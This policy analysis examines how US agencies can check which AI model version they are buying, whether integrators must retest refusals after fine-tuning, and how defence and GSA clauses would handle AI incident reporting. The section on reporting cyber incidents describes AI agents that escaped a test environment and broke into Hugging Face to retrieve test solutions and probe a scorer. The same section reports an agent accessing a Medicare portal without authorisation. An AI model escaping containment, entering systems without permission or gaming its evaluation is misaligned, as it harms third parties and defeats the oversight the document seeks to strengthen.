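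Access may be a bigger obstacle than skill for the refusal test. The cloud provider's automated monitoring would flag thousands of harmful requests from the integrator's account as misuse, and the provider might suspend the account. The integrator needs written permission from the cloud provider, and also from the developer if the developer's usage policy forbids such requests. It also needs continued access to the version of the original model it built on, so that it can compare its product with that version.

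A specialist would need access to the whole product, including its tools, with the filters on and then off. The specialist wouldn't need A's documents. Made-up files would be enough, and using them would keep D outside GSA's clause.

If the test shows that fine-tuning has weakened refusals, the integrator may not be able to repair the model. In *SafeTune*, one repair took 2.9 seconds and raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, while medical performance barely changed. But the method edits the model's weights, which a company that tunes a commercial model through a cloud provider's service usually can't do. It would have to change its training data, add a filter or go back to the original model.

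The same lack of control makes it less clear who is responsible. The European Commission says control over the weights may help to decide who has modified a model, such as when a customer fine-tunes it through an online service. A contract can avoid a dispute over this by naming the company that must run the test.

### Would retesting cost more than it reveals?

Integrators can reasonably object that if every change triggered a full safety evaluation, small companies would stop improving their products or stop selling to the government. There are far more products than models, most of them do dull work, and many change every few weeks.

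Thorough testing can be expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and the listed costs total about $358,000, more than the $300,000 a year that A's order was worth in the earlier example. Safety tests don't have to involve such long games, but testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also takes many steps.

A retest might not reveal much either. Two of Gringras's three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in results and scaffold choice only 0.5%, so a careless retest could mostly measure the quirks of the benchmark. A slightly weaker refusal in document-review software also matters less because an official who wanted help with a weapon could try D's public chatbot.

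Repeating the training to see how often it goes wrong would be even less practical. A company needs at least 59 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than one run in 20 fails, and no small integrator will do that for one agency. It can instead test the one version it intends to install, which is the version the agency needs to know about.

The objection seems right about severe-risk tests for ordinary products, but it is much weaker against a refusal test after fine-tuning. That test needs only short answers to a fixed list of requests, and it would have detected the 29.5-point drop in *SafeTune*. Gringras also concludes that each configuration needs its own test, because averages across models hid large differences between them.

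### I's document-review product

Suppose an integrator uses the developer's model without fine-tuning. Its product adds a system prompt, retrieves passages from the agency's files and splits long documents into parts, but it can't run code or send anything outside the agency. The developer's dangerous-capability results are still useful to the agency. The product gives the model little new ability to act, so repeating those tests would probably waste money. The integrator should run the refusal test once on the complete product, with document-splitting switched on, and run the shorter version when it changes the prompt or the document collection.

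Now suppose the agency authorises the integrator to fine-tune the model on past reviews every quarter. The integrator would have to run the full refusal test before each new version goes live. If the agency's reviews concern benefit claims, that is probably enough. If they concern export licences for laboratory equipment, the model may learn something from them that the developer never tested for, and the agency should pay for a specialist to look at it.

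If the integrator later lets the product search the web, write code and email its findings to other agencies, the agency is no longer buying the same kind of product. The developer may have reported that the model couldn't complete a network attack, but it may have tested the model with weaker tools than these. The agency should insist on a new evaluation before it switches those features on, and should ask the developer which scaffolding it used in its tests.

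A can put most of this into its order without a promise from D. Reseller R can deliver a test report on the finished product just as it delivers the software, so A doesn't need a flowdown clause to ask for one. R would get the report from I, which has a direct commercial reason to cooperate. A could also make payment for each new version conditional on the report. GSA's clause already requires R to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, but R can hardly do that unless someone has measured the change's effect on them.

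## How can an agency know which model version it is getting?

An agency can find out which version of a model it is using from the cloud account's settings and logs, but it usually has to ask the account holder for them. Federal purchasing and security records mostly name only a product or a cloud service. GSA's language-model clause requires a contractor to give notice when it replaces a model, but the contractor may learn of the change too late to do so.

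The version matters because a test report describes the version that Developer D tested. If D later releases a new version under the same name, Agency A may keep relying on a report about a model it no longer uses.

### Names that stay put and names that move

Every request that Integrator I's document-review product sends includes a model name. Some names always refer to the same version. For example, OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The shorter name gpt-4o is an alias that OpenAI can point to any version. It referred to the May 2024 version until October 2024, when OpenAI switched it to the August version, so companies whose software used the alias got a different model without changing their code.

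A model name without a date isn't always an alias, and developers change how they name models, so an agency has to check the documentation rather than guess from the name's format.

These switches can affect behaviour that safety tests measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made it much more inclined to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and users saw the same model name throughout.

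A dated name is better, but it identifies only the model, not the infrastructure that runs it. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, even though Anthropic hadn't replaced the models.

A also has to trust that Cloud Provider C is running the named model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercially hosted copies of Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the copies gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original weights. Hosts may, for instance, compress a model to run it more cheaply. A can't repeat this comparison if D keeps the model's weights secret, but Integrator I could compare the answers from C's copy with those from D's own service.

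### Upgrades and retirements

Developers and cloud providers retire old model versions, and what happens next depends on the service and the customer's settings. In 2025, Microsoft offered Azure customers three settings for OpenAI's models. Customers could have the model upgraded whenever Microsoft chose a new default version, have it upgraded only when the old version was retired, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refused, their product stopped working on the retirement date.

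Bedrock rejected requests for a retired version. AWS generally gave at least six months' notice before retiring a version, while Anthropic promised at least 60 days for models on its own service. These policies may have changed since.

An automatic upgrade keeps the product working when a model version is retired, but it may leave officials using a version that nobody has tested in that product. Without the upgrade, the product would stop working, which is disruptive but easy to notice. The agency is better off refusing automatic upgrades and having the integrator move to the next version before the current one is retired. The integrator controls the upgrade setting, so the agency has to ask for this in its order.

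OpenAI set different retirement dates for GPT-5.5 in its own products and in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call a model. Suppose A's staff used GPT-5.5 both in ChatGPT and in a document-review product that called it through the API. Between the two dates, one tool would have moved to another model while the other still ran GPT-5.5. A could not have relied on a notice about ChatGPT to know which model the document-review product was running.

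Cloud providers can also set their own retirement dates, so A needs the date for the service that I uses, which may differ from the one on D's website.

### When several models can answer

Some services choose a model for each request. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions handled requests instead. Microsoft sold a similar router on Azure whose responses included the name of the model that answered, so a customer could log it.

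An integrator can also build a fallback into its own product that switches to a second model when the main one is busy. If the fallback handles one request in 50, a tester who tries 20 prompts has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. The agency needs the names of all the models that can answer, with a test report for each.

### One model under two names

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. A finding that Mythos 5.1 can break into computer networks would therefore apply to Fable 5.1 too, even if the report's cover names only Mythos 5.1. But a refusal rate measured on one may not hold for the other, because their safeguards differ.

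The model's name can therefore mislead an agency in both directions, so the agency needs to record the underlying model separately from the safeguards around it. This also applies to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose "Cyber Permissive" version has a separate label but shares the family name.

### Delays in government regions

Cloud providers often release models later in their government regions than in their commercial ones, because a model may need further security approval first. An official who looks up D's latest test report may therefore be reading about a version that A can't get yet.

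The delay can be useful because other customers have time to discover problems. But if D retires the old version before C offers the new one in the government region, A will have to switch to another developer's model or do without the product for a while. R should give A the retirement schedule for C's government region before A places the order.

### What do existing records capture?

A contract's line items state what the agency is buying and the price. For AI, they would typically name a product and a quantity, such as 500 subscriptions to ChatGPT Enterprise. The entries on GSA's purchasing page are no more specific. This makes sense because a subscriber normally wants new models as they arrive, without amending the contract each time. A's order with Reseller R might describe only document-review software and not mention D.

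FedRAMP authorises cloud services, and its public marketplace lists them by service. Cloud providers sometimes give more detail. In 2025, when AWS announced security approvals for models on Bedrock in GovCloud, it named individual versions, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku. An agency can learn from such an announcement which versions it may use in the region, but not which of them an integrator's product calls.

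Agencies' public inventories of AI uses name the product or vendor at most, and often neither. They seem to have no separate field for a model version. The entry for the Food and Drug Administration's chatbot, Elsa, could have stayed the same when the chatbot switched from Claude to Gemini. Agencies also compile the inventories only once a year, which is too slow for models that change every few months.

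A bill of materials for AI could record much more, listing the models, datasets and software inside a product as software bills of materials already do for code. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. Both can record a model's version and a hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. SPDX also has a field for a safety risk assessment.

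A bill of materials format doesn't oblige anyone to fill it in. The integrator can't compute a hash for a model that runs on the cloud provider's servers, because it doesn't have the model file. The cloud provider or the developer would have to supply the hash, and the agency would have to trust that it was correct. The list can also become out of date overnight if the integrator's software uses an alias instead of a fixed identifier. Still, a bill of materials that named every model by its fixed identifier would be a clear improvement on the other records.

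### The GSA clause's disclosure duties

GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system within 30 days of winning the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The June draft gave contractors until the date in the contract, or 120 days after starting work if the contract gave no date, to disclose all language models "used or made available". It also required them to name the companies in the four supply-chain roles.

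The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the words "or made available", which, read literally, covered every model a contractor's staff could open at work, even if no one used it for the government. The Coalition proposed limiting the list to models the contractor actually used. That list would still have identified the model in A's product.

Neither Legal 500 nor MeriTalk mentions this opening list in its account of the issued clause. The list may have been dropped, so A should ask for one in its order. Without it, A could receive notice that I had replaced a model whose name A was never given.

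The issued clause does require R to disclose changes made for foreign governments. This could reveal useful facts about a model's history, but R could comply without saying which version it supplies.

The clause's rule on intermediate steps might be more helpful. Besides a summary of those steps, the contractor must provide an administrative audit trail that the agency's software can read. MeriTalk doesn't report that the trail must include the model's identifier. That field would be easy to add, because at least one product already puts a model name in every request.

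### Which change notices survived?

Most of the June draft's notices survived in some form:

| Change | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days' written notice beforehand | The same |
| New developer, operator, integrator or service provider | 30 calendar days' written notice beforehand | Unclear |
| Move to a successor version | Reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions together, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions) | If an outside provider retires the model, notice within 5 business days of the provider's own notice, and best efforts to give access to the successor |
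| More bias, weaker guardrails, or worse performance or truthfulness | Notice within 7 calendar days of identifying the change | Notice within 7 calendar days |
| Changes made to satisfy a foreign government | 30 calendar days' written notice beforehand, plus a certification within 30 days of award | Disclosure after due diligence; advance notice unclear |

Legal 500's list of deadlines includes the 30-day rule for a replaced model, and FedScoop confirms the seven-day rule for weakened guardrails. The notice about new suppliers is less certain because the issued text does not define the four roles, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes. R would be wise to give notice if I moves its product from C to another cloud, since that could change who handles A's documents and which filters screen the answers.

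PilieroMazza describes a fixed overlap between versions in the June draft, but the overlap doesn't appear in Legal 500's account of the issued clause. An overlap lets an agency run the same refusal test on the old and new models and compare the results. If the old version is gone by the time the agency gets the successor, the agency can only compare the new model's results with whatever results it kept from the old one.

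It is also unclear how large a change has to be before the 30-day rule applies. Replacing Claude with Gemini plainly counts. A move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 might count too, or R might call it a routine update. Legal 500 advises contractors to have procedures that distinguish routine updates from "Material Changes", which suggests that some updates won't need 30 days' notice. A could resolve this by stating in its order that any change of model identifier is material.

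The notices may contain less than A needs. The June draft required a notice of weakened guardrails to describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and any new limitations. For the issued version, FedScoop reports only what triggers a notice and when it is due. If GSA dropped the requirements for what a notice must describe, R could tell A that a guardrail had become weaker without giving a measurement. A can ask for a measurement in its order.

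Legal 500 adds that the clause has separate rules for emergency changes. These seem necessary, because if D found that a version could leak other customers' documents, nobody would want A to keep using it for another month until the notice period ended.

### How much warning would A get?

Suppose a developer announces on a Monday that it will retire its model in 60 days, and the reseller hears the same day. The reseller has five business days to tell the agency, so the agency learns of the retirement by the following Monday and has 53 days left. That is probably enough time for the integrator to test the successor and for the agency to look at the results.

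But the developer's notice will probably go to the cloud provider rather than the reseller, and the cloud provider will email the address on the integrator's account. If the integrator takes three weeks to pass it on, only about 39 of the 60 days will be left. The reseller might count the five days from when it heard the news, while the agency might count them from the announcement. Legal 500 gives the deadline as five business days "after the provider's notice", which slightly favours the agency but doesn't settle who must have received the notice.

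The clause's other reporting rule helps little here. R must report a material violation within 72 hours of actually knowing of it, so a reseller that never learns of a change does not have to report it. If D sees no government data, the clause doesn't require it to warn anyone.

An agency can avoid most of this confusion by making the company that receives the email notices responsible for forwarding them. The agency's order could require the reseller to have the integrator send it every retirement or version notice within one business day. The integrator can promise this without negotiating with the developer.

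### Can contractors give notice of changes they don't know about?

The Coalition called the June draft's notice requirements impracticable for contractors that use somebody else's model. It said these contractors can't compel a developer to give advance notice and often won't know that the model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from what the developer or operator had disclosed.

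This objection is right about silent changes. If C adjusts a filter without telling anyone, neither R nor I can give A 30 days' warning, and penalizing them wouldn't produce the information. The seven-day rule was already more lenient than the Coalition suggested, because under the June draft the seven days started when the contractor identified the change. But a contractor that never tests its product never identifies a change, so it never has to send a notice. A should pair the rule with the regular refusal tests that I can run on its finished product.

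The objection is much weaker for ordinary version changes. The contractor usually chooses between a fixed name and an alias, and often chooses whether to accept automatic upgrades. If it picks the fixed name and refuses upgrades, its product should stay on one version until the contractor moves it or the version retires. The contractor then decides the date of the move and can easily give 30 days' notice. A contractor that chooses an alias for convenience and then says it couldn't have known about a change has caused much of the problem itself.

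Release notes are also a reasonable source. They are public, and one person at the integrator could check them every week for every agency that uses the product. They often lack a measurement of how a change affects refusals in a particular product, but the integrator would have to supply that anyway.

GSA seems to have accepted part of the argument, since the new five-day deadline runs from the provider's notice, so R doesn't have to predict a retirement. The Coalition's wording would also be a sensible limit on the 30-day rule if "reasonably discoverable" includes anything in the provider's public notices or I's logs.

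### A specimen record for A

The record A needs puts its deployed system beside D's published test report. Here D's model is called D-4, and the entries are invented:

| Field | A's document-review product | D's test report | What A can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | d-4-2026-08-15, a fixed name | d-4-2026-08-15 | Same version |
| Other models that may answer | d-4-mini-2026-06-02, when D-4 is busy | Not tested | A needs a report on the smaller model |
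| Host and region | C's government region | D's own service | C should confirm that it runs the same weights |
| Safeguards outside the model | C's input filter; no output filter | Refusals tested with D's input and output filters on; capabilities tested with them off | The capability findings are usable, but the refusal rate may not hold |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | Same |
| Instructions and documents | I's system prompt, version 12; searches A's files | No system prompt or search | I must run its own refusal test |
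| Tools and scaffolding | Splits long files; can't run code | Can run code and search the web | D tested with more powerful tools |
| Reasoning setting | Medium | Maximum | D's setting probably drew out more ability |
| Dates | In use since 2 November 2026; retires in this region on 30 June 2027 | Tests finished on 10 August 2026 | I should plan its move by May |
| Evidence | I's request logs for 16–20 November | Report published on 20 August 2026 | A should check the logs again each quarter |

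The integrator can fill in most of the product column from its own settings and logs. The cloud provider has to supply the details of its filters and confirm the weights. The developer's column comes from a document the developer has already published, so it doesn't need to sign anything. If that document leaves any of these fields blank, the agency can ask the developer to fill them in.

R should send A a new copy of the record whenever an entry in the product column changes, and A should keep the old copies. Suppose D announces next spring that d-4-mini-2026-06-02 sometimes leaves out passages when it summarises long files. A could tell from the record that the smaller model could have answered some of its requests, and between which dates. I's logs, if it had kept them, would show which documents A's officials need to review again.

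## Would the defence rules on reporting cyber incidents work for AI incidents?

The Pentagon's reporting procedure would suit AI incidents fairly well, but its trigger would miss many important ones. Under DFARS 252.204-7012, a subcontractor several steps below the prime contractor must report a cyber incident directly to the department within 72 hours, but only if the incident affects systems, information or services that the subcontractor uses for defence work. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems. If a US agency had been using OpenAI's models through a cloud provider at the time, probably neither the defence clause nor GSA's language-model clause would have required anyone to tell the agency.

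### What triggers a report under the defence clause

The clause protects "covered defense information", which is roughly unclassified information that the government requires companies to safeguard, such as technical data with military uses. It covers information that the Pentagon marked and gave to the contractor, as well as information that the contractor collected or produced for the contract.

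The clause's December 2019 text, DoD's *Safeguarding covered defense information and cyber incident reporting*, defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system or its information, or that have an actual or potential adverse effect on either. The definition doesn't require a human attacker or bad intent, so an AI agent's actions can qualify. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* lists the clause as unchanged by the Pentagon's 2026 rewrite of its rules.

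A contractor must report an incident that affects an unclassified contractor system handling covered defense information, or the information on that system. It must also report an incident that affects its ability to provide support that the contract identifies as critical to military operations. The duty to report therefore depends on how the incident affected the contractor's own defence work. The part of the clause on information systems does not cover an incident on a classified network, where the Pentagon used Claude.

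After discovering an incident, the contractor must:

1. look for evidence of compromise, including which computers, accounts and data the incident affected, and check other systems on its network;
2. report to the Pentagon's online portal within 72 hours of discovery, using a digital certificate that the department has approved;
3. send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center;
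4. keep images of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after reporting, and give the department access for forensic analysis if it asks.

The 90 days give the department time to decide whether it wants the evidence. The 90-day requirement doesn't oblige a company to have kept logs in the first place, which could be a problem if the model runs on a service that stores no prompts.

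### Reports that skip the chain

The contractor must put the whole clause into subcontracts "or similar contractual instruments" if the work involves covered defense information or the critical support. This includes subcontracts for commercial items, and the contractor can't change the wording except to identify the parties.

A subcontractor that discovers an incident reports it directly to the Pentagon, without waiting for the companies above it to pass the report along. The department's system assigns the report a number, which the subcontractor gives to the prime contractor or the next company above it as soon as practicable. That company learns that an incident occurred but doesn't necessarily see the report.

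Outside cloud providers have separate terms. If a contractor uses one to handle covered defense information, it must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security standards equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level. The provider must also comply with the paragraphs on reporting, malicious software, evidence, forensic access and damage assessment. (A cloud service that a contractor operates for the government itself comes under a different clause, 252.239-7010.)

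Suppose Agency A is a defence agency, its documents contain covered defense information, and these outside-cloud terms apply to its product. Integrator I must make sure that Cloud Provider C will report incidents. But C doesn't have to follow the flowdown paragraph, so the cloud terms don't require it to pass anything to Developer D. Even if C is a subcontractor and receives the whole clause, it must pass the clause to D only if D's work involves covered defense information. If C runs the model and D never sees A's documents, D probably has no duty to report.

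### How well has the clause worked?

One settlement suggests that the terms for outside clouds are easy to neglect. On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced that two affiliated defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to resolve allegations under the False Claims Act. According to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), the government alleged that the companies had stored sensitive information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP standard or the Pentagon's terms on incident reporting and evidence. It also alleged that they lacked security plans and some required controls.

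The case followed a whistleblower's lawsuit. That is a little worrying, because a missing term in a cloud agreement has no visible effect until an incident happens, and even then the Pentagon may not know that a report is missing. We can't tell from one settlement how often companies report late or leave out the flowdown, and this one involved alleged failures to prepare for incidents, not late reporting.

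The Pentagon has also reduced its checks on contractors. It had planned to start the second phase of CMMC, its certification programme for contractors' cybersecurity, in November 2026. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) implements a memo of 13 July that suspended that phase. Contracting officers must remove or revise the programme's requirements in existing contracts, though programme offices may still ask for self-assessments. Contractors must still comply with 252.204-7012, but the department will rely more on their own accounts of whether they do.

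Agencies must also be able to act on the reports they receive. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, made 12 recommendations on cloud security. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the GAO told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response. The defence clause doesn't cover these civilian agencies, but an agency that hasn't finished preparing for an ordinary cloud breach would probably struggle with a report that a model had behaved strangely in a test.

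### The 2023 proposals for civilian agencies

In *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (October 2023), DoD, GSA and NASA proposed standard government-wide cybersecurity terms for contracts with companies that develop or run information systems for agencies. They left incident reporting to a companion proposal, FAR case 2021-017.

Two of its features would be useful for AI. It described compliance as "material to eligibility and payment", which would make it easier to bring a False Claims Act case against a contractor that lied about complying. It also required an annual search for signs of compromise in the more sensitive systems outside the cloud, which is useful because a 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery has no effect until someone finds the incident.

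The proposals don't seem to have replaced the Pentagon's clause. Agencies were supposed to remove duplicate requirements once a final rule existed, but the July 2026 deviation still directs defence contractors to 252.204-7012. The overhauled FAR's list of clauses for commercial suppliers also omits the proposed incident clause. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rules were unfinished or had stalled.

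### The incident duty in GSA's clause

GSA's clause requires the contractor to report an incident that affects a language model "used in the performance of the contract" and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of Government Data. The contractor must report as soon as possible. According to MeriTalk, it must do so within 72 hours of discovery and then give daily updates until it resolves the incident. According to Legal 500, it must also preserve evidence for 90 days and use a reporting form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence.

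The June draft was broader. According to Mondaq, it covered "any incident" affecting a contractor or third party that handled Government Data, even if the data wasn't affected. A fire at I's office might have counted. Incident reporting was one of the topics that members of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had raised about the March draft. The narrower trigger should spare contracting officers some useless notices.

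GSA also added a way to avoid duplicate reports. If a system has FedRAMP authorisation, a report made under FedRAMP rules, CISA rules or another federal cybersecurity requirement can satisfy the clause. The report must contain substantially the same information, and the contracting officer must receive it at the same time.

This works well when C is the prime contractor. It is harder in the document-review example, because C may not know who A's contracting officer is. C's report would have to pass through I and Reseller R to reach A. If each company reported only to the next one and used its full 72 hours, A would learn of the incident after nine days. The Pentagon avoids this delay by having companies report to it directly.

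### July 2026: OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face

Some of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), the models escaped a restricted testing environment, exploited unknown flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and retrieved test solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

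The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Suppose A was using an OpenAI model on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. If OpenAI never handled A's documents, the defence clause probably didn't flow down to it. Even if OpenAI had accepted the clause, it might have had nothing to report. The agents' escape from the test environment looks like a cyber incident, since the definition of a compromise includes some violations of a system's security policy. But OpenAI would have had to report it to the Pentagon only if it had affected a system containing covered defense information or had interfered with the critical support. A test environment would not normally contain such information.

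Hugging Face might have had to file a report itself if it was a defence contractor and the agents had reached a system with covered defense information. From that report, the Pentagon would have learned about Hugging Face's data, but not whether A's model was safe to keep using.

GSA's clause wasn't in effect in July, but its current text would probably have led to the same result. The attack didn't affect AWS's copy of the model or put A's documents at risk. A could argue that the incident "may affect" its data because its product contained the same model, which had just proved able to break into networks. The concern is reasonable, but the argument strains the clause, which requires that the incident itself may affect the data.

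The June draft might have led to a different answer if OpenAI had run the model for A on its own servers, because OpenAI would then have handled Government Data, and an escape from its test environment was arguably an incident affecting OpenAI. On Bedrock, OpenAI handled no Government Data, so even the June draft would probably not have changed the answer.

A would have heard about this attack anyway. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and SC Media covered it on 23 July, which was 72 hours after OpenAI's finding, counting by date. A formal duty to report would matter more if the victim didn't notice the intrusion or preferred not to disclose it.

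### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

Neither US clause would have required a report to an American agency that used the same model through a cloud provider. The portal wasn't a US defence contractor's system and contained no data from A's order. GSA's clause also had not taken effect, but it would not have required a report even if it had.

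The dates show one delay before OpenAI discovered the access and another before it told the government. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 3 September, a week before it told the government. A deadline could have shortened that second delay. It would not have shortened the first, which lasted at least a month, because the 72 hours start only when the company discovers the incident. Discovering the access sooner would have taken better monitoring, or something like the regular searches in the 2023 proposal.

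The result might be the same if the portal had belonged to A. Records that an agent from D's laboratory took from A's website would not be Government Data, because A had not submitted them to the model under its contract. The defence clause covers contractors' systems, so it might not apply to a website that A ran itself. Other data breach laws could require notice, but A's AI contract might not, which would be strange given that its clause is about safeguarding AI systems.

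The table covers the case where C hosts D's model, D receives none of A's data and, for the defence clause, A's documents contain covered defense information.

| Event | Report under the defence clause? | Report under GSA's clause? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies A's documents from I's servers | Yes | Yes, if the servers count as part of the language-model system |
| The model in A's product shows an official files that the official has no right to see | Probably | Yes |
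| D's agents break into an unrelated company during a test | No | No |
| D discovers in a test that A's model can escape from an isolated environment | No | No |
| Someone steals the original model's weights from D | No | Probably not |

### What an AI trigger would have to add

Both clauses base reporting on whether an incident affected a particular company's systems or a particular customer's data. That makes sense for a cyber intrusion, but an agency using an AI model also needs to know when the model has done something dangerous to somebody else, because the same model could do it again in the agency's product.

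A workable trigger could cover any case in which D has good reason to believe that one of its models:

- entered a computer system without the owner's permission;
- got out of the environment that D had built to contain it; or
- disabled or evaded the monitoring that D relied on.

The duty would apply during training, testing and D's internal use as well as after release, whether or not the incident involved customer data. It should cover models that agencies use and unreleased models that D is developing to replace them. Otherwise D could choose not to report an incident because the model had a different name, even if A was due to receive that model two months later.

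The reporting period could start when D has good reason to suspect its own model, even if its investigation is unfinished. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report. Its technical report came out on 26 August. Waiting for a document of that quality would have left agencies without official notice for more than a month.

The report would also need to contain different information. To decide whether to keep using a model, A needs to know the model's identifier, which safeguards were on, which tools the model had and whether D has been able to reproduce the behaviour. A list of compromised user accounts doesn't help with that decision. D would have to preserve the exact model version, its instructions and a record of its actions. This could be a lot of material. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

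The Pentagon's numbering system would be worth copying. D doesn't know who A is, so it could report to one government office and give the report number to C. C could send the number to every customer that uses the affected model, and R would pass the number on to A, which could then ask the office for the details. The companies in between would know that a report existed without having to read it.

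D would first have to agree to this, because neither clause flows down to it in A's example. If D doesn't report an incident, a promise by R to report wouldn't fill the gap, because R would usually not know about the incident.

### Over-reporting

Developers design tests to provoke bad behaviour. In OpenAI's test without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its target in nearly half the cases. If each of those cases required a report, the government would receive thousands of reports about tests that were working as intended, and officials would soon stop reading them.

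So the trigger should cover an agent that attacks a real company, but not behaviour that stays inside a test environment built to contain it, such as an attack on a dummy network. A might want to know about a very alarming test result even if nothing escaped, but that information belongs in D's published test reports, where A can read it without D having to report it within 72 hours.

GSA's requirement for daily updates would also need to change. A stolen password has a fairly clear resolution, but a developer may need months to change how a model behaves and may never be certain that it has succeeded. Between 20 July and 26 August, OpenAI would have had to send 37 daily updates. Agencies would probably learn as much from three reports: one within 72 hours, one when the developer knows the cause and one after it has fixed the problem.

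### Secrecy

A report made soon after an incident could help attackers if it leaked. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and a description of those flaws would have been dangerous if it had reached thousands of cloud customers before Hugging Face fixed them. D may also want to keep competitors from learning what an unreleased model can do, and the victim may want to stay anonymous.

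The defence clause partly addresses this by requiring the government to protect information that identifies a contractor or reveals its trade secrets, but the exceptions are wide. The Pentagon may share the information with investigators and with organisations that the incident could affect, or for national security purposes. It may also use the incident report itself for any lawful government purpose. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could reasonably worry about who would see its report and how they would use it.

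Sending agencies a short notice and the central office a fuller confidential report would reduce the problem. The notice could give the model version, the kind of behaviour and any precaution A should take, and leave out the victim's identity and the technical method. Secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads the details, but a weak reason to keep A from learning that an incident happened.

### Unclear definitions

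Covered defense information often carries a mark that a contractor can check. Even so, under the clause the contractor has to judge whether information passed to a subcontractor still qualifies, and consult the contracting officer if necessary. An "AI safety incident" has no such mark. If the contract required D to report whenever a model was deceptive or uncontrolled, lawyers for D and A could still be disputing what those words mean when the 72-hour deadline passed.

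Entry into a system without the owner's permission is easier to establish, but some cases are still hard. An agent might use a password it found on a public page, or fill in a government form for a user who had no right to the records. D might say that the agent was following instructions. The trigger can avoid that argument if it depends on whether the system's owner had allowed the access, and blame can be decided later.

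The definition of escape also needs a limit. An agent that reaches one blocked website because of a faulty filter has left its environment, and so has one that copies itself to a stranger's server. The contract could require an immediate report only if the agent reached a system outside D's control or D could not rule this out, and let D report the rest in a quarterly list. Some borderline cases would remain, and D should be able to report one without admitting that it had to.

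## Which safety conditions need the developer's own promise, and how could it be obtained?

An agency needs the developer's own promise when a condition governs how the developer behaves, such as following its safety framework or protecting its model's weights from theft, or requires warnings that only the developer could give. It doesn't need one for a condition that a particular version passed a particular test, because a reseller can meet that condition by supplying that version with proof that it passed. The easiest commitment to get from the developer is a signed statement addressed to every federal buyer. A direct agreement could bind the developer more firmly, but it isn't clear that any existing agreement includes safety promises that apply when the model is supplied through another company's cloud.

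### Facts about a model and promises about a company

Suppose Agency A orders a document-review product and requires that a named outside laboratory has tested the product's model for the ability to break into computer networks. This is a product condition, and Reseller R can meet it by offering a product whose model has a published report from that laboratory. Developer D had to cooperate with the laboratory, because only D could hand over the model before its release, but it did so before A placed the order and owes A nothing more.

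A conduct condition applies to what the developer itself does, for example that D follows its safety framework or protects its weights from theft. A report that D guarded its weights well last year is little evidence that it will do so next year, when A will still be using the product.

A continuing duty requires somebody to act after the sale, such as by telling the agency when a model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. The integrator can take on part of this duty by watching the developer's public notices, but only the developer can warn of a danger it has discovered and not published.

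The agency can rewrite some conduct conditions as product conditions. For example, instead of asking the developer to promise to follow its safety framework, the agency can refuse to pay for any version without an auditor's report that the developer followed the framework before release. The auditor still needs the developer's permission to investigate, and the report covers only the versions the agency buys. It wouldn't cover a more capable model that the developer was using internally, which may be where the framework matters most. It also wouldn't protect the model's weights from being stolen after the audit.

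### What have people proposed?

Public proposals for federal AI purchasing are often vague about contract terms. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require companies to prove some models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". GovWin expected such an order to put a formal testing requirement into federal AI purchases.

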